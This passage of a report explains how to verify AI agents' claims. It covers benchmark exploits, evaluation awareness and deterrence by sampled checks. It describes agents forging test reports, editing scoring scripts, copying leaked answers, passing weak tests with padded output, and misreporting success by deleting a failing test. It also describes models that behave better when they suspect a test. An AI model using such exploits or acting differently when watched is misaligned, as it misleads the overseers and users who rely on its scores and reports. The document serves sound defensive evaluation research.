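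Finally, an agent can draw a false conclusion from real tool output. In an example by Basu, a medical agent reads a blood pressure of 120/80 and concludes that the patient has a low risk of heart disease. A receipt can confirm the reading but not the conclusion. The agents in OverclaimBench read real files and then made false claims about how many they had read. A complete set of receipts would expose this kind of error, because checking the claims only requires counting. It is harder to check whether the agent understood what it read. Sello's receipts contain only hashes of the inputs and outputs, so an owner who wants to check an agent's conclusions must also keep the outputs.

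## How can a test keep the tested agent from forging its score?

Companies use benchmark scores to choose AI models, and researchers use them to track progress. A benchmark gives an agent a set of tasks, and a grader checks the results and decides the score. To grade a programming task, the benchmark usually has to run the agent's code. Besides solving the task, that code can change files, print false results or interfere with other programs.

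### From the agent's work to the published number

Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Agent?*, describe a task from DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming jobs. The agent must extend a small programming language so that the expression "abcdef"[::2], which takes every second letter, returns "ace". In many benchmarks, the score for such a task comes about in five stages:

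| Stage | What happens | What the agent or its code can reach |
|---|---|---|
| Work | The agent edits the language's source code | Its whole workspace, which sometimes contains the tests or answers |
| Test run | The benchmark runs the new code on test expressions | The tests and their tools, if they share the agent's environment |
| Output | The test program reports which tests passed | The report, because the agent's code runs inside or next to the test program |
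| Grading | The grader reads the report and decides | What the grader reads, and sometimes the grader itself |
| Publication | The operator publishes the share of tasks passed | Nothing directly, but every earlier forgery raises the number |

Even a flawless grader gives a false score if the agent's code can write the report that it reads.

Houlamy and colleagues sort the known attacks into six classes:

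- Leaked answers: the agent finds the expected answers and copies them. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, mention a model that got about a quarter of its correct answers on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software bugs, by copying the official fixes from the projects' histories.
- Forged results: the agent's code reports passes for tests that failed or never ran.
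- Altered tests: the agent changes the tests or the tools they rely on.
- Interference between tests: one test leaves behind a file or program that changes the result of the next.
- Output that attacks the grader: one grader reserved as much memory as the agent's output told it to, so a huge number could have used up all the memory on the machine.
- Misused access: the agent uses a permitted network service for something the task doesn't require, such as looking up a solution.

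How often agents cheat on their own varies widely. Hamin and Edelman, of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), searched the center's old evaluation logs for successes that came from cheating. They found such successes in at least 4.8% of logs for CVE-Bench, where agents attack vulnerable software, but in only about 0.3% for SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked part of SWE-bench. Wang and colleagues cite METR tests in which two models from 2025 exploited flaws in more than 30% of runs.

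### BenchJack and the limits of patching

Wang and colleagues built BenchJack to find out how high a score an agent could get without doing any of the work. The program directs a coding agent to attack a benchmark. The agent maps how the benchmark computes its scores, looks for eight common kinds of flaw, and then writes an exploit. The exploit has to go through the benchmark's official procedure and may use only information and actions available to a tested model.

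BenchJack reached near-perfect scores on nine of ten popular benchmarks without solving any tasks. On the tenth, AgentBench, it scored below 90%. It also reported 219 separate flaws, most of which affected either one task or the whole benchmark. The benchmark-wide flaws made the near-perfect scores possible, typically because the agent and the grader shared an environment or because the grader relied on output that the agent's code could change.

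These results mean that the soundness error of these nine benchmarks was close to 1. They don't show that the published scores are false, because BenchJack studied each benchmark to break it, and an ordinary agent may not.

Wang and colleagues then had another coding agent repair the flaws. After one round, almost none of the original exploits worked. But when BenchJack searched again, it found new ones, and the share of tasks it could cheat on fell by more than half for only four benchmarks. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, were still highly vulnerable. A patch can block one way of forging a report, but the agent's code can still reach the report and forge it another way.

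The four benchmarks that improved started with better designs, including stronger isolation and stricter output formats. Three rounds of repairs brought all four below 10%, and WebArena and OSWorld to zero. Zero means that BenchJack found no further exploits, though a better attacker still might.

### SplitBench

SplitBench, the system that Houlamy and colleagues propose, runs the tests in one place and judges the results in another. For the "ace" task, it works like this:

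1. The agent works in its own environment. When it stops, SplitBench copies the source files that the agent changed. Altered tools, edited tests and programs that are still running stay behind.
2. SplitBench puts the copied files into a fresh copy of the original environment and builds the new version of the language.
3. An outside grader, called the Oracle, sends in test expressions such as "abcdef"[::2], but not the expected answers.
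4. A small program called the adapter runs the agent's code on each expression and returns the outputs. This environment has no network access.
5. SplitBench checks the format and size of the outputs, and the Oracle compares them with the expected answers.
6. SplitBench destroys the environment and starts the next case, meaning the next test or group of tests, in a fresh one.

As in commit-then-challenge, SplitBench fixes the agent's files before it reveals the inputs. The agent's code may take over the whole test environment and return any output, but a message that all tests passed has no effect. The code has to return the expected answer, "ace", and if the tests are good, the easiest way to do that is to solve the task. The Oracle's code can be public, and only the expected answers, any unreleased test inputs and a random seed have to stay secret.

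To find out whether existing benchmarks could switch to this design, Houlamy and colleagues had AI agents convert Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE. The agents converted 180 of the 202 tasks, at a median cost of about $10 each. Most of the other 22 either set a speed target or required something that a set of files can't contain, such as a running server. A second AI agent reviewed every conversion and found security problems in 67 of them, which the first agent then had to fix.

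SplitBench and the original graders gave the same verdict on 98.7% of 1,374 attempts by two ordinary agents. In 12 of the 18 disagreements, the agent had changed the test files or added tests that didn't work. In five others, the original grader had counted crashed tests as passed. The 98.7% excludes seven attempts that SplitBench did not grade because of a conversion mistake. Counting them all as disagreements would lower the rate to 98.2%.

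### Why a quarter of the attacks passed

Houlamy and colleagues then told Claude Opus 5.5 to get a passing verdict without solving the task. In the harder version of the test, the agent could read all the grading code but not the hidden answers. SplitBench rejected 126 of the agent's 168 completed attempts (75%). Of the 42 that passed, 33 exploited weak tests in the original benchmarks, and none exploited a flaw in SplitBench itself.

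In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent has to count the tokens in a dataset and write the total to a file. The original test checks only whether the correct number appears somewhere in that file. One attacking agent wrote a file containing every number below ten million. The Oracle had kept the answer secret, but the file still passed because SplitBench keeps the original tests of every benchmark it converts. A stricter test could prevent this, for example by requiring the file to contain a single number.

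Three other attacks returned the right outputs without the code the task asked for. In one task, the agent had to make a software library reject text with line breaks in a certain place. The attacking agent left the library unchanged. Its code took over the adapter, looked for the line breaks itself and reported a rejection whenever it found one. Hiding the answers doesn't help much when an agent can work them out this easily from the inputs.

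SplitBench also has a gap that Houlamy and colleagues accepted to save effort. Most DeepSWE tasks include regression tests, sometimes thousands of them, which check that old features still work. In 87 of the 112 DeepSWE conversions, SplitBench relies on the benchmark's own report on these tests, which the agent's code can forge. An agent could therefore break old features and still pass, although it can't forge the results for the new feature in the same way.

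The 75% is hard to compare with results from the original graders. When the same model attacked those graders, 71 of its 96 completed attempts passed, and SplitBench rejected 55 of the 71. But the model's safeguards had interfered with most of its attempts, so the 96 may not be typical. In a separate set of 429 prepared attacks, the original graders accepted 230 and SplitBench accepted none. SplitBench's result means little, because Houlamy and colleagues admitted a conversion only after it had rejected all the attacks prepared for it.

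### Detecting tampering or locking the grader

An operator can also leave the grader in place and monitor what happens around it. BenchShield, by Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026), records which files the agent could read or change, what reached the tests, and where the final score came from. The infrastructure produces most of this record, much like the ledger outside the harness in the previous section. AI auditors then examine what can't be determined from the record alone, such as whether a downloaded file contained the answers.

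A flawed task doesn't make every run dishonest, because an agent may never use the flaw. Zheng and colleagues therefore tested whether BenchShield can tell the two apart:

| Type of run | Right verdict | Wrong verdict | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, no flaw used or reported | 34 | 0 | 0 |
| Honest, on a task with a known flaw | 37 | 3 | 10 |
| Replay of a known exploit | 50 | 2 | 8 |

BenchShield was right in 96% of the runs where it gave a verdict, or 84% of all runs if the 18 undecided ones count as failures. It never certified an exploit as clean, but it wrongly flagged three honest agents.

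A language model that saw only the agent's transcript and the task's result was right 36% of the time. This comparison favours BenchShield because Zheng and colleagues chose tasks where a verdict depends on evidence from the run itself. The full check costs $5 to $10 per run, mostly for the AI auditors.

Locking the grader removes the need to determine whether an agent cheated. *RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) tested this on three machine learning tasks. In each task, an agent improves a model, and a script in the agent's workspace computes the score. The agent can cheat by editing that script or by training on the test data. The benchmark locks the script by computing the score with an untouched copy from outside the workspace, and it locks the test data by blocking access to them during training.

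Scripted attacks tried both ways of cheating 120 times for each of two models and each combination of locks:

| Locked part | Edits to the script change the score | Agent trains on test data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Scoring script | 0% | 100% |
| Test data | 100% | 0% |
| Both | 0% | 0% |

Each lock stopped one form of cheating but not the other. When Atinafu and Cohen only asked agents to improve the score, the agents edited the scoring script in about half of the runs and never tried to read the test data. Locking the script made these edits useless but increased the median runtime by roughly 25–31%.

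The half includes any edit to the script, so some of the edits may have been innocent. The two models were also small and old, and current agents may behave quite differently. The result for the locks matters more because it depends on what the agent can reach, not on how capable it is. But the data lock covers only the routes that Atinafu and Cohen monitored, and they note that their logging can miss a file that a separate program reads.

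From 178 flawed tasks, Zheng and colleagues estimated that running the tests in a separate environment would have blocked the exploit in 82–95% of those where agents saw hidden material, changed protected files, brought in undeclared files or supplied their own score. It would not have helped with graders that treat a crash as a pass, or with tests that are too weak. SplitBench fails a case if the code crashes, but weak tests remain a problem, as the file with ten million numbers shows.

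### Do graders mark fabricated answers correct?

A grader that the agent cannot tamper with can still accept invented data. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, found this flaw in their own benchmark, ComtradeBench. An agent has to download trade records from an unreliable service, remove duplicates and submit the result. The grader checked the format, the log and whether the number of records matched the agent's declared count, but it never compared the records with the true ones.

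A submission made up entirely of invented records scored 0.987, the same as the correct one. An empty file with a tidy log scored 0.648. Correct records with a contradictory description lost about 0.4 points, so an agent could score higher by inventing everything consistently than by describing real data badly.

Zhang and colleagues then examined the graders of eight other benchmarks. They ran three of them on prepared answers and judged the other five by reading the source code:

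| Benchmark | What the grader mainly checks | Can a fabricated answer score as high as a correct one? | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| ComtradeBench | Format and the agent's own description | Yes | Ran the grader |
| τ-bench | Final state of a database | No | Ran the grader |
| BFCL | Match with a specified function call | No | Ran the grader |
| GAIA | Final answer | No | Ran the grader |
| SWE-bench | Test results | No | Read the code |
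| WebArena | Outcome, partly through a language model | Mostly no | Read the code |
| AgentBench | Mostly outcomes | Mostly no | Read the code |
| OSWorld | Final state of the computer | Partly | Read the code |
| ToolBench | A language model's opinion | Yes | Read the code |

SWE-bench does well in Zhang and colleagues' analysis, which considers what happens when a wrong answer reaches an intact grader. But BenchJack got nearly full marks on SWE-bench Verified without solving anything, by interfering with the results before they reached the grader. A benchmark has to pass both kinds of test.

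An agent can pass some tests by doing nothing. In τ-bench, where agents handle customer requests, 5 of 115 retail tasks require no change to the database and no particular reply, so an agent that takes no action passes all five.

ComtradeBench had another problem, which a better grader alone would not have solved. The harness itself retried failed downloads, removed duplicates and submitted the data, so the score barely depended on the model. A simple script without any AI scored 96.8, and two leading models scored 97.5. When Zhang and colleagues left the harness's work to the models and compared the records with the true ones, the average scores of eight models ranged from 0 to 0.974.

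### Fresh questions and hidden answers

One Terminal-Bench task tests a program on three fixed inputs, and an attacking agent submitted a program that just looked up the three answers.

Random inputs keep an agent from passing a test with stored answers. Suppose the test draws three inputs at random from a million possible ones, and the agent has stored 1,000 answers. The chance that it has stored the answers to all three is (1,000/1,000,000)<sup>3</sup>, or one in a billion. SplitBench generates random inputs from a secret seed wherever the original test used random inputs, but it doesn't add random inputs to tests that used fixed ones.

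A benchmark can also generate entire tasks. ComtradeBench creates its records from a seed, so its operator can produce new sets and know the exact answers. The operator could publish the seed's hash before the agents start and the seed afterwards, so that outsiders can recreate the tasks and confirm that nobody changed them for a particular model. This approach works only if a program can produce both the task and its answer. Realistic bugs in a payments service, each with a reliable test, are harder to generate than lists of trade records.

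For such tasks, operators usually hide part of the test. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends adding hidden tests whose values differ from those the agent can see. A program that has only memorised the visible answers then fails.

Hidden tests don't help if the answers are public elsewhere. One task in the study by Zheng and colleagues asked the agent to identify which records belonged to the same customer. The agent found the task's source files online, downloaded the correct groupings and submitted them in the required format, and they got full marks because they were correct. According to CAISI's *Background*, the evaluation company Scale AI saw performance fall by about 15% when it blocked Hugging Face, a website that hosts many benchmarks. CAISI now runs its coding evaluations without internet access, but allows agents in cybersecurity tests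 to install software and visit approved sites, because real security work involves both.

A grader can keep the expected answers private, but anyone who tests a model on its developer's servers has to send the questions there, and the developer could keep a copy for training. The developer can also work out the answers if it can submit as often as it likes and see the score each time, by changing one answer at a time and checking whether the score changes. SplitBench prevents this by giving its results only to the benchmark's operator, as long as the operator doesn't pass every score on.

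### Attested evaluation

Hidden answers protect the score from the agent, but they make it harder for outsiders to check whoever runs the test. An AI company that tests its own model could publish a false score.

Part of the solution is to keep evidence that someone else can regrade. SplitBench stores the outputs from every case. BenchShield seals its record of each run in a file, and its checker always computes the same structural verdict from that file. An auditor who has the stored outputs and the hidden answers can recompute SplitBench's score without rerunning the agent, but the public can't because it doesn't have the answers.

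Hardware attestation could narrow this gap. The operator would first publish a commitment to the hidden answers and then run the grader in a trusted execution environment, the protected area of a processor described earlier. The chip would sign

Hash(grader's code, agent's files, commitment to the answers, nonce, score).

Anyone could then check, without seeing the answers, that the published grader computed this score from these files and the answers fixed beforehand. Jin and colleagues' guardrail scheme signs an agent's responses in much the same way.

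The signature wouldn't show which model wrote the files, so the agent's run would need separate evidence. The signature also wouldn't reveal that the operator ran the agent ten times and published only the best result, unless a public log numbered every run. Someone with physical access to the machine might forge the signature, and an AI company testing its own model has that access. An attested grader with a weak test would still accept the file with ten million numbers.

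### What secrecy costs

Public tests let outsiders find mistakes. Wang and colleagues cite an audit in which OpenAI found flawed tests in more than half of the SWE-bench Verified tasks it sampled. SWE-bench also publishes logs of the runs behind its leaderboard. CAISI notes that after users discovered that agents could find fixes in the projects' histories, others could use those logs to assess how much this had affected the results. Only the operator could have made these checks if the tests and logs had been secret.

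Secrecy can hide weak tests as well as protect good ones. Attacking agents exposed weak tests in 34 of SplitBench's 180 tasks, but they needed access to the tasks to do so. In 20 of those 34 tasks, only agents that could also read the grading code succeeded.

CAISI suggests publishing logs for a representative part of the tasks and keeping the rest hidden. If even that is impossible, evaluators can still describe their settings and explain how they looked for cheating. CAISI also suggests sharing solutions only on request, so that other researchers can examine them but they are less likely to end up in training data.

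SplitBench allows a different compromise, in which the operator publishes all the grading code and hides only the data. The published code can still reveal answers, though. In one converted task, where the agent has to find the best move in a chess position, the attacking agent read the move in a comment in the Oracle's code. The AI agents that converted and reviewed the task had both left the comment in.

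## What if the checked system can tell when it is being checked?

SplitBench can stop an agent from forging its score, but not from behaving differently when nobody is scoring it. Genuine evidence from a test may show only how the system behaves during tests. Signatures and outside records don't help, because the record of the test is already accurate. The best-known example of a system behaving differently under test comes from the car industry.

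### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Cars sold in the United States must meet limits on pollutants such as nitrogen oxides (NOx). In the laboratory test, a driver runs the car on rollers, following a published schedule of speeds called the FTP-75, while instruments measure the exhaust. The schedule simulates about 18 km of city driving. For the diesel cars in this case, the NOx limit was 0.07 grams per mile, or about 0.043 grams per kilometre.

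A fixed schedule makes results comparable, but it also makes the test easy to recognise. When a car is tested on rollers, for example, its wheels turn while the steering wheel stays still. In a notice of violation sent to Volkswagen on 18 September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) listed the signals that the cars' software used to recognise a test: steering wheel position, speed, engine running time and air pressure. According to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*, the software turned on the full emissions controls only during a test, and in normal driving the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted NOx.

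The discrepancy had come to light a year earlier. Thompson, Carder and colleagues (2014), in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States*, put portable instruments into three diesel cars and drove them on five routes in California. Two of the cars also went through the FTP-75 at the state regulator's laboratory. *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (WVU Today, 2015) identifies these two as Volkswagens.

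| Car | NOx in the laboratory | NOx on the road |
|---|---|---|
| A (Volkswagen) | 0.022 g/km, about half the limit | 15–35 times the limit |
| B (Volkswagen) | 0.016 g/km, under half the limit | 5–20 times the limit |
| C | No result | At or below the limit, except about 10 times the limit on a hilly rural route |

Car A therefore emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much NOx on the road as in the laboratory. A cold start can't explain the difference, because engines normally emit more NOx just after one, and only the laboratory cycle included a cold start.

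Thompson and colleagues limited their conclusions to these three cars, and their measurements couldn't reveal the cause. According to the EPA's notice, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and unexpected driving conditions before it admitted to the software. But the study didn't need access to the software to show that the laboratory results were a poor guide to ordinary driving. It was also cheap, with funding of about $69,000 according to slides by Carder, Besch and colleagues (2016).

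A road test can also miss excess emissions. Car B averaged six times the emissions limit on a drive of nearly 4,000 km between California and Washington State, but it stayed below the limit on flat stretches with cruise control set to 120 km/h. It would have passed a test done only on those stretches.

European officials were already working on road tests before the scandal. The International Council on Clean Transportation, which had commissioned the West Virginia study, also analysed 97 trips by 15 diesel cars in ICCT (2014). Most of the European data in that report came from members of a working group that was preparing to add on-road measurements to the European Union's approval rules. Since September 2017, new models have had to pass a road test as well as a laboratory test. On the road, they could at first emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit of 80 milligrams of NOx per kilometre, which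 fell to 1.43 times for new models from 2020.

The road test has no fixed speed schedule for software to recognise, but it does have rules about trip length, road mix, temperature and altitude. A manufacturer could still tune a car to behave well only within those ranges. The US EPA instead told manufacturers that it would add tests designed to look for software that recognises a test, as Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen* reports.

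### How often do AI models recognise a test?

An AI model can recognise tests without being programmed to. It may notice that a company's name sounds invented, or that a password is suspiciously easy to find. Researchers call this ability evaluation awareness, and they call it verbalized when the model states its suspicion in its reasoning. A model can also suspect a test without saying so.

The rates at which models recognize tests are high and rising. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes figures from Anthropic's November 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, a report on the model's abilities and risks. In 43% of audit transcripts, a judge concluded from the model's internal activity that it treated the situation as a test and that this influenced a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were 32% to 36%. *Like US models, Chinese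 AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of being tested to nearly the level of their US counterparts within months.

Counting only the suspicions that models write down would miss some of their awareness of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained a simple classifier on the activations of each of six openly available models. In every model, the classifier separated test prompts from ordinary ones with an AUC above 0.7. This is well short of perfect, and it shows only that the activations contain the information, not that the model uses it. *Where we are on evaluation awareness* adds that Anthropic accidentally trained two models on how their written reasoning looked, which may have taught them to leave out suspicions of being tested.

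A single percentage can also mislead because it depends on how awareness is measured. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared six ways of measuring awareness in open models and found that the results were barely correlated. For example, a model that is good at labelling prompts as tests doesn't necessarily change its answers when a prompt looks like a test.

### Does recognising a test change what a model does?

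A model that writes "this appears to be a test" may still behave as it would have otherwise. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that mentioned a test also refused more requests and got better safety scores. These correlations don't show that suspecting a test changed the models' behavior, because a crudely harmful request might cause both the suspicion and the refusal.

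Researchers change a model's belief about whether it is being tested and compare its behavior. In *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a speaker from Apollo Research describes a model that took more covert actions after passages about testing were removed from its reasoning. Inserting such passages into other transcripts reduced covert actions. However, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a study by Knecht and colleagues in which the same kind of intervention on open reasoning models had at most small effects on their answers.

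*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports the clearest change in a recent model. The experiment used a task with a tempting but dishonest shortcut, and in some runs the prompt began with the line "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour."

| Model | Took the shortcut without the line | Took the shortcut with the line |
|---|---|---|
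| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

peralice calls the work tentative, and these figures come from one task chosen because it had been revealing before. On a whole set of similar tasks, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model. But it did exploit a weak grader in an ordinary programming benchmark, and peralice's impression was that it lied and overclaimed about as often as Opus 5.5. Someone who saw only the 10% would probably have thought it much more honest.

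Recognising a test doesn't always improve behaviour, though. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how OpenAI's agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six models did worse in the tests than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was for raised its success rate substantially if the description was right and lowered it if not.

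This may also explain the result for Fable 5.2, because the added line said that the benchmark measured behaviour. An agent that thinks a test is about speed may ignore a warning that it would respect if it thought the test was about safety. So although Volkswagen's cars performed best when they were being tested, a verifier can't assume that a model will too.

AI companies disagree about how much their tests can show, and the answer probably differs between models. Anthropic wrote in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 could largely distinguish tests from real use, but with "only modest behavioral effects" so far. Transformer reported that Apollo Research had concluded that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra recognised tests so often that its low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence either way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also warns that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish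 reliability.

### Tests that look like ordinary work

A verifier can try to remove clues that a system is being checked. A convincing fake company with years of emails is hard to invent, so OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* starts from real conversations. OpenAI removes identifying details, keeps the beginning of each conversation, and has the new model write the next reply. The prompts look like ordinary use because they come from real users. A verifier can plant items in real material for the same reason.

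Replay works less well for agents, since it also has to imitate the websites, files and people that the agent would have dealt with. In another study, OpenAI also warned that older public conversations may not show the failures that occur in current use, because people now use AI differently.

A more basic difficulty is knowing whether the disguise worked. The model might lie if asked, and a classifier of its activations has to be tested on examples from both testing and deployment. *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* points out that validating any such measure requires data from real deployment. If the verifier has to collect that data anyway, it may as well check the real work directly.

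### Live samples and outcomes

If the verifier chooses which jobs to examine only after they are finished, the agent has no test to recognise while it works. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misreporting of success in about 2% of them. In one session, the agent said it had converted a project's tests, but it had deleted a test it couldn't get to work.

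If 2% of sessions contain such a case, a random sample of 150 has a 95% chance of including at least one, although the reviewer still has to notice it. The main drawback is that the harm may already be done. Customers may also object to someone reading their sessions, and a sample drawn only from those who agree may not be typical.

A verifier can also measure the outcome and ignore the agent's account of it. The instruments in the West Virginia cars measured what came out of the exhaust, so the software's reports didn't matter. For a coding agent, a verifier might measure how often customers' payments fail in the month after the agent changes the payments service, which the agent can't improve by sounding careful in a test.

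But outcomes often arrive late and have several causes. Payments may fail because of a bank, and a service with a serious security hole can run for years before anyone attacks it. Outcome measurements work best for frequent failures that someone will notice.

### How likely does detection have to be?

Checking every job takes a lot of effort, but a small chance of being caught may be enough if the penalty is large. Suppose that an honest job is worth 0 to the prover, that cheating gains g if the verifier misses it, and that it costs L if the verifier catches it. With a detection probability p, the expected gain from cheating is

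(1 − p)g − pL.

This is negative when g < p(g + L), so checks deter cheating if

p > g / (g + L).

For g = 10 and L = 190, the threshold is 10/200, or 5%. At a detection probability of 4%, cheating gains 2 on average, and at 6% it loses 2.

Here, p is the chance that cheating is detected, not the share of jobs the verifier examines. If the verifier catches only half of the cheating in the jobs it examines, it has to examine more than 10% of all jobs.

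The calculation also fails if the prover can recognise checks. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 jobs are checks that always catch cheating, and the prover recognises 80 of them. It behaves well in those 80 and cheats in the other 920, which include only 20 checks. Its chance of being caught each time it cheats is 20/920, or about 2.2%, so it still gains by cheating even though the verifier checks twice as many jobs as the formula seems to require.

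Brazilek and Ornament (2026), in *Plan B for Alignment*, suggest making real work resemble a test. A model that misbehaves only when it is sure nobody is testing it would then rarely be sure. They haven't tested the idea, and Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest a risk, since agents did worse when they misunderstood what a test was for.

### Covert adversaries

Cryptographers have a formal version of this kind of deterrence. They traditionally designed protocols for participants who follow the rules but are curious about others' secrets, or for malicious ones who will try anything. In *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (2007), Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell added a case in between. A covert adversary is willing to cheat in any way unless it is too likely to be caught. A protocol has a deterrence factor of ε if honest participants have at least an ε chance of detecting any successful attempt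 to cheat.

For example, suppose one party supplies an encrypted program that the other has to run without seeing inside it. The supplier prepares two copies, and the other party picks one at random to open and inspect, then runs the unopened one. If the supplier cheats on one copy, it is caught half the time. With ten copies, nine of them opened, it is caught 90% of the time. A 50% chance of missing a cheat (the soundness error) would be useless for most cryptographic purposes, but the example with g = 10 and L = 190 needs far less protection than that.

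### False alarms and indifferent models

Aumann and Lindell's definition also requires that honest participants practically never accuse an innocent one. Checks on AI agents can't promise this. If the verifier wrongly penalises honest work with probability f, honesty has an expected cost of fL, and the condition becomes

p > (g + fL) / (g + L).

With f = 2%, the threshold in the example rises from 5% to 6.9%. False alarms may have a worse effect on the penalty. Suppose 10 of 1,000 jobs involve cheating and the verifier catches five of the 10. It also flags about 20 of the 990 honest jobs, so only one in five accusations is correct. Few verifiers would cancel a contract on that basis. If they cut the penalty from 190 to 90, the threshold doubles to 10%, even without counting the false alarms. A second, more careful check of each flagged job can justify a severe penalty again.

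It is also unclear what a penalty means to an AI model. The company that runs the agent can lose money or customers, so the formula fits the company fairly well. But the model may have no information about the inspection policy, and it doesn't necessarily weigh gains against losses. In peralice's experiment, the warning hardly affected Fable 5.1, while Fable 5.2 cheated much less.

Developers can penalise cheating during training by lowering the reward whenever a check catches it. But this also favours cheating that the check misses, which may teach the model to hide its cheating better.

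Even a prover that responds to penalties will risk likely detection for a large enough gain. If g is 1,000 instead of 10 and L stays at 190, checks deter cheating only if the probability of detection is above 84%. An agent that could disable its own monitoring with a single undetected action might never face the penalty, so a verifier has to prevent such actions instead of relying on deterrence.

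## How would one design evidence for a given task?

No single kind of evidence covers everything an agent says about a job. A verifier can work out what to ask for in five steps:

1. Split the report into separate claims, and word each one so that some observation could contradict it.
2. For each claim, find the cheapest way to make it look true when it is false.
3. Choose evidence that makes this forgery fail. Then look for the next cheapest one, and stop when forging takes more effort than the prover would gain from it.
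4. Decide how often the check may accept a false claim and how often it may reject a true one.
5. Write down what stays unproved.

The first step is usually to rewrite the claim. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a firm that says "a person approves every external email". Before anyone looks at a record, Zhao wants the firm to specify the policy, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle the claim and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. The claim then becomes that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March fell within a permission that a person had approved beforehand. This is narrower than the original, but the records can show it to be false. In Zhao's invented records, one email went out after a confirmation in the agent's chat window, but the server that issues permissions had none for it,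 so the claim is false. Zhao calls the case of another email undecidable because the firm had lost the server's log for that hour, and a person may have approved the email even though no record remains. Zhao hasn't yet tested the method on real claims.

The last step also has precedents. Brömme gives every evidence claim a field for its limitations, and *Record Sufficiency* (2026) mentions records of changes to public registries that list which claims they support and which they don't.

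### A classifier with 92% accuracy

A company gives an agent 20,000 labelled customer messages, half of them complaints, and tells it to train a classifier that recognises complaints. Training takes ten minutes on a GPU that costs $3 an hour. The agent's report makes four claims:

- It used only the permitted data.
- The model it delivered is the one it trained.
- The model's accuracy is 92%.
- It tried only one configuration, meaning one choice of settings such as the model's size and learning rate.

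The cheapest way to forge the accuracy is to type "92%". The verifier can prevent this by measuring the accuracy itself:

1. The agent sends the hash of the complete model, including the code that prepares the messages.
2. The verifier draws 1,000 fresh labelled messages from the same source, which the agent has never been able to read.
3. The agent hands over the model. The verifier checks the hash and runs the model on its own machine, without network access.

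The hash keeps the agent from adjusting the model to the 1,000 messages or delivering a different model afterwards. Without network access, the classifier can't pass each message to a larger model.

If the true accuracy is 92%, the score on 1,000 messages still varies by chance, with a standard error of

√(0.92 × 0.08 / 1,000) ≈ 0.0086,

or 0.86 percentage points. An observed accuracy of 88% is therefore about 4.7 standard errors below the claim. A model that is really 92% accurate would do that badly less than once in 100,000 tests.

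Most results will be less clear, so the verifier needs a cutoff before it sees the score. With a cutoff of 900 correct answers, the chances are:

| True accuracy | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| 92% | 99% |
| 91% | 88% |
| 90% | 53% |
| 88% | 3% |

The check usually catches an exaggeration of four points but often misses one of two points. To tell 92% from 91% with about a 1% chance of error either way, the verifier would need roughly 17,000 messages, which would cost $3,400 instead of $200 at 20 cents per label. The agent should also get only one try. If it could submit an 88% model 20 times, with fresh messages each time, it would have about a 42% chance of passing at least once.

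A failed check doesn't prove that the agent lied. The agent may have honestly measured 92% on 500 messages it had set aside. That measurement has its own standard error, so the gap between 92% and 88% would be only 2.7 standard errors, which is still suspicious but could happen by bad luck. If 3% of the verifier's labels are wrong, a model that is truly 92% accurate will score about 89.5% on average and probably fail. The new messages may also differ from the old ones. In *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of AI coding agents, the improvements agents achieved on one year's data shrank by two thirds on a later year's data.

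A genuine high score can still be worthless. If 92% of the messages were complaints, a program that always answers "complaint" would score 92%. Zhao therefore recommends comparing every score with this kind of trivial baseline. In the actual task, the baseline is 50%.

### What the accuracy check doesn't cover

The agent might have trained the model as it said, downloaded it, or picked the best of twenty models trained partly on forbidden data. If each method produces a model that gets 920 of the 1,000 messages right, the accuracy check can't show which method the agent used.

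The easiest way to verify the training data and the model's origin is to train the model again. The agent hands over its training script and random seed, and the verifier runs the script in a closed environment that contains only the permitted data. If the new model has the same hash as the agent's, the script and the permitted data are enough to produce the agent's model. The run costs 50 cents of GPU time. The verifier also has to read the script, because it could contain extra data or even the finished model in encoded form. Alternatively, the verifier could keep the model it trained, and then it would no longer matter where the agent's copy came from.

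The rerun can't rule out that the agent looked at other data when it chose its settings. It also requires training that gives identical results each time, which is realistic for a small model on one GPU but much harder for a large model.

If training takes 1,000 GPU-hours, a rerun costs another $3,000. The verifier may then prefer to confine the agent from the start and inspect a record, kept outside the agent's control, of every file it opened. Files left over from earlier runs need particular attention. In *ResearchGym* (2026), a test of AI research agents, one agent couldn't generate the data it needed, so it searched the computer and copied the data from an earlier run.

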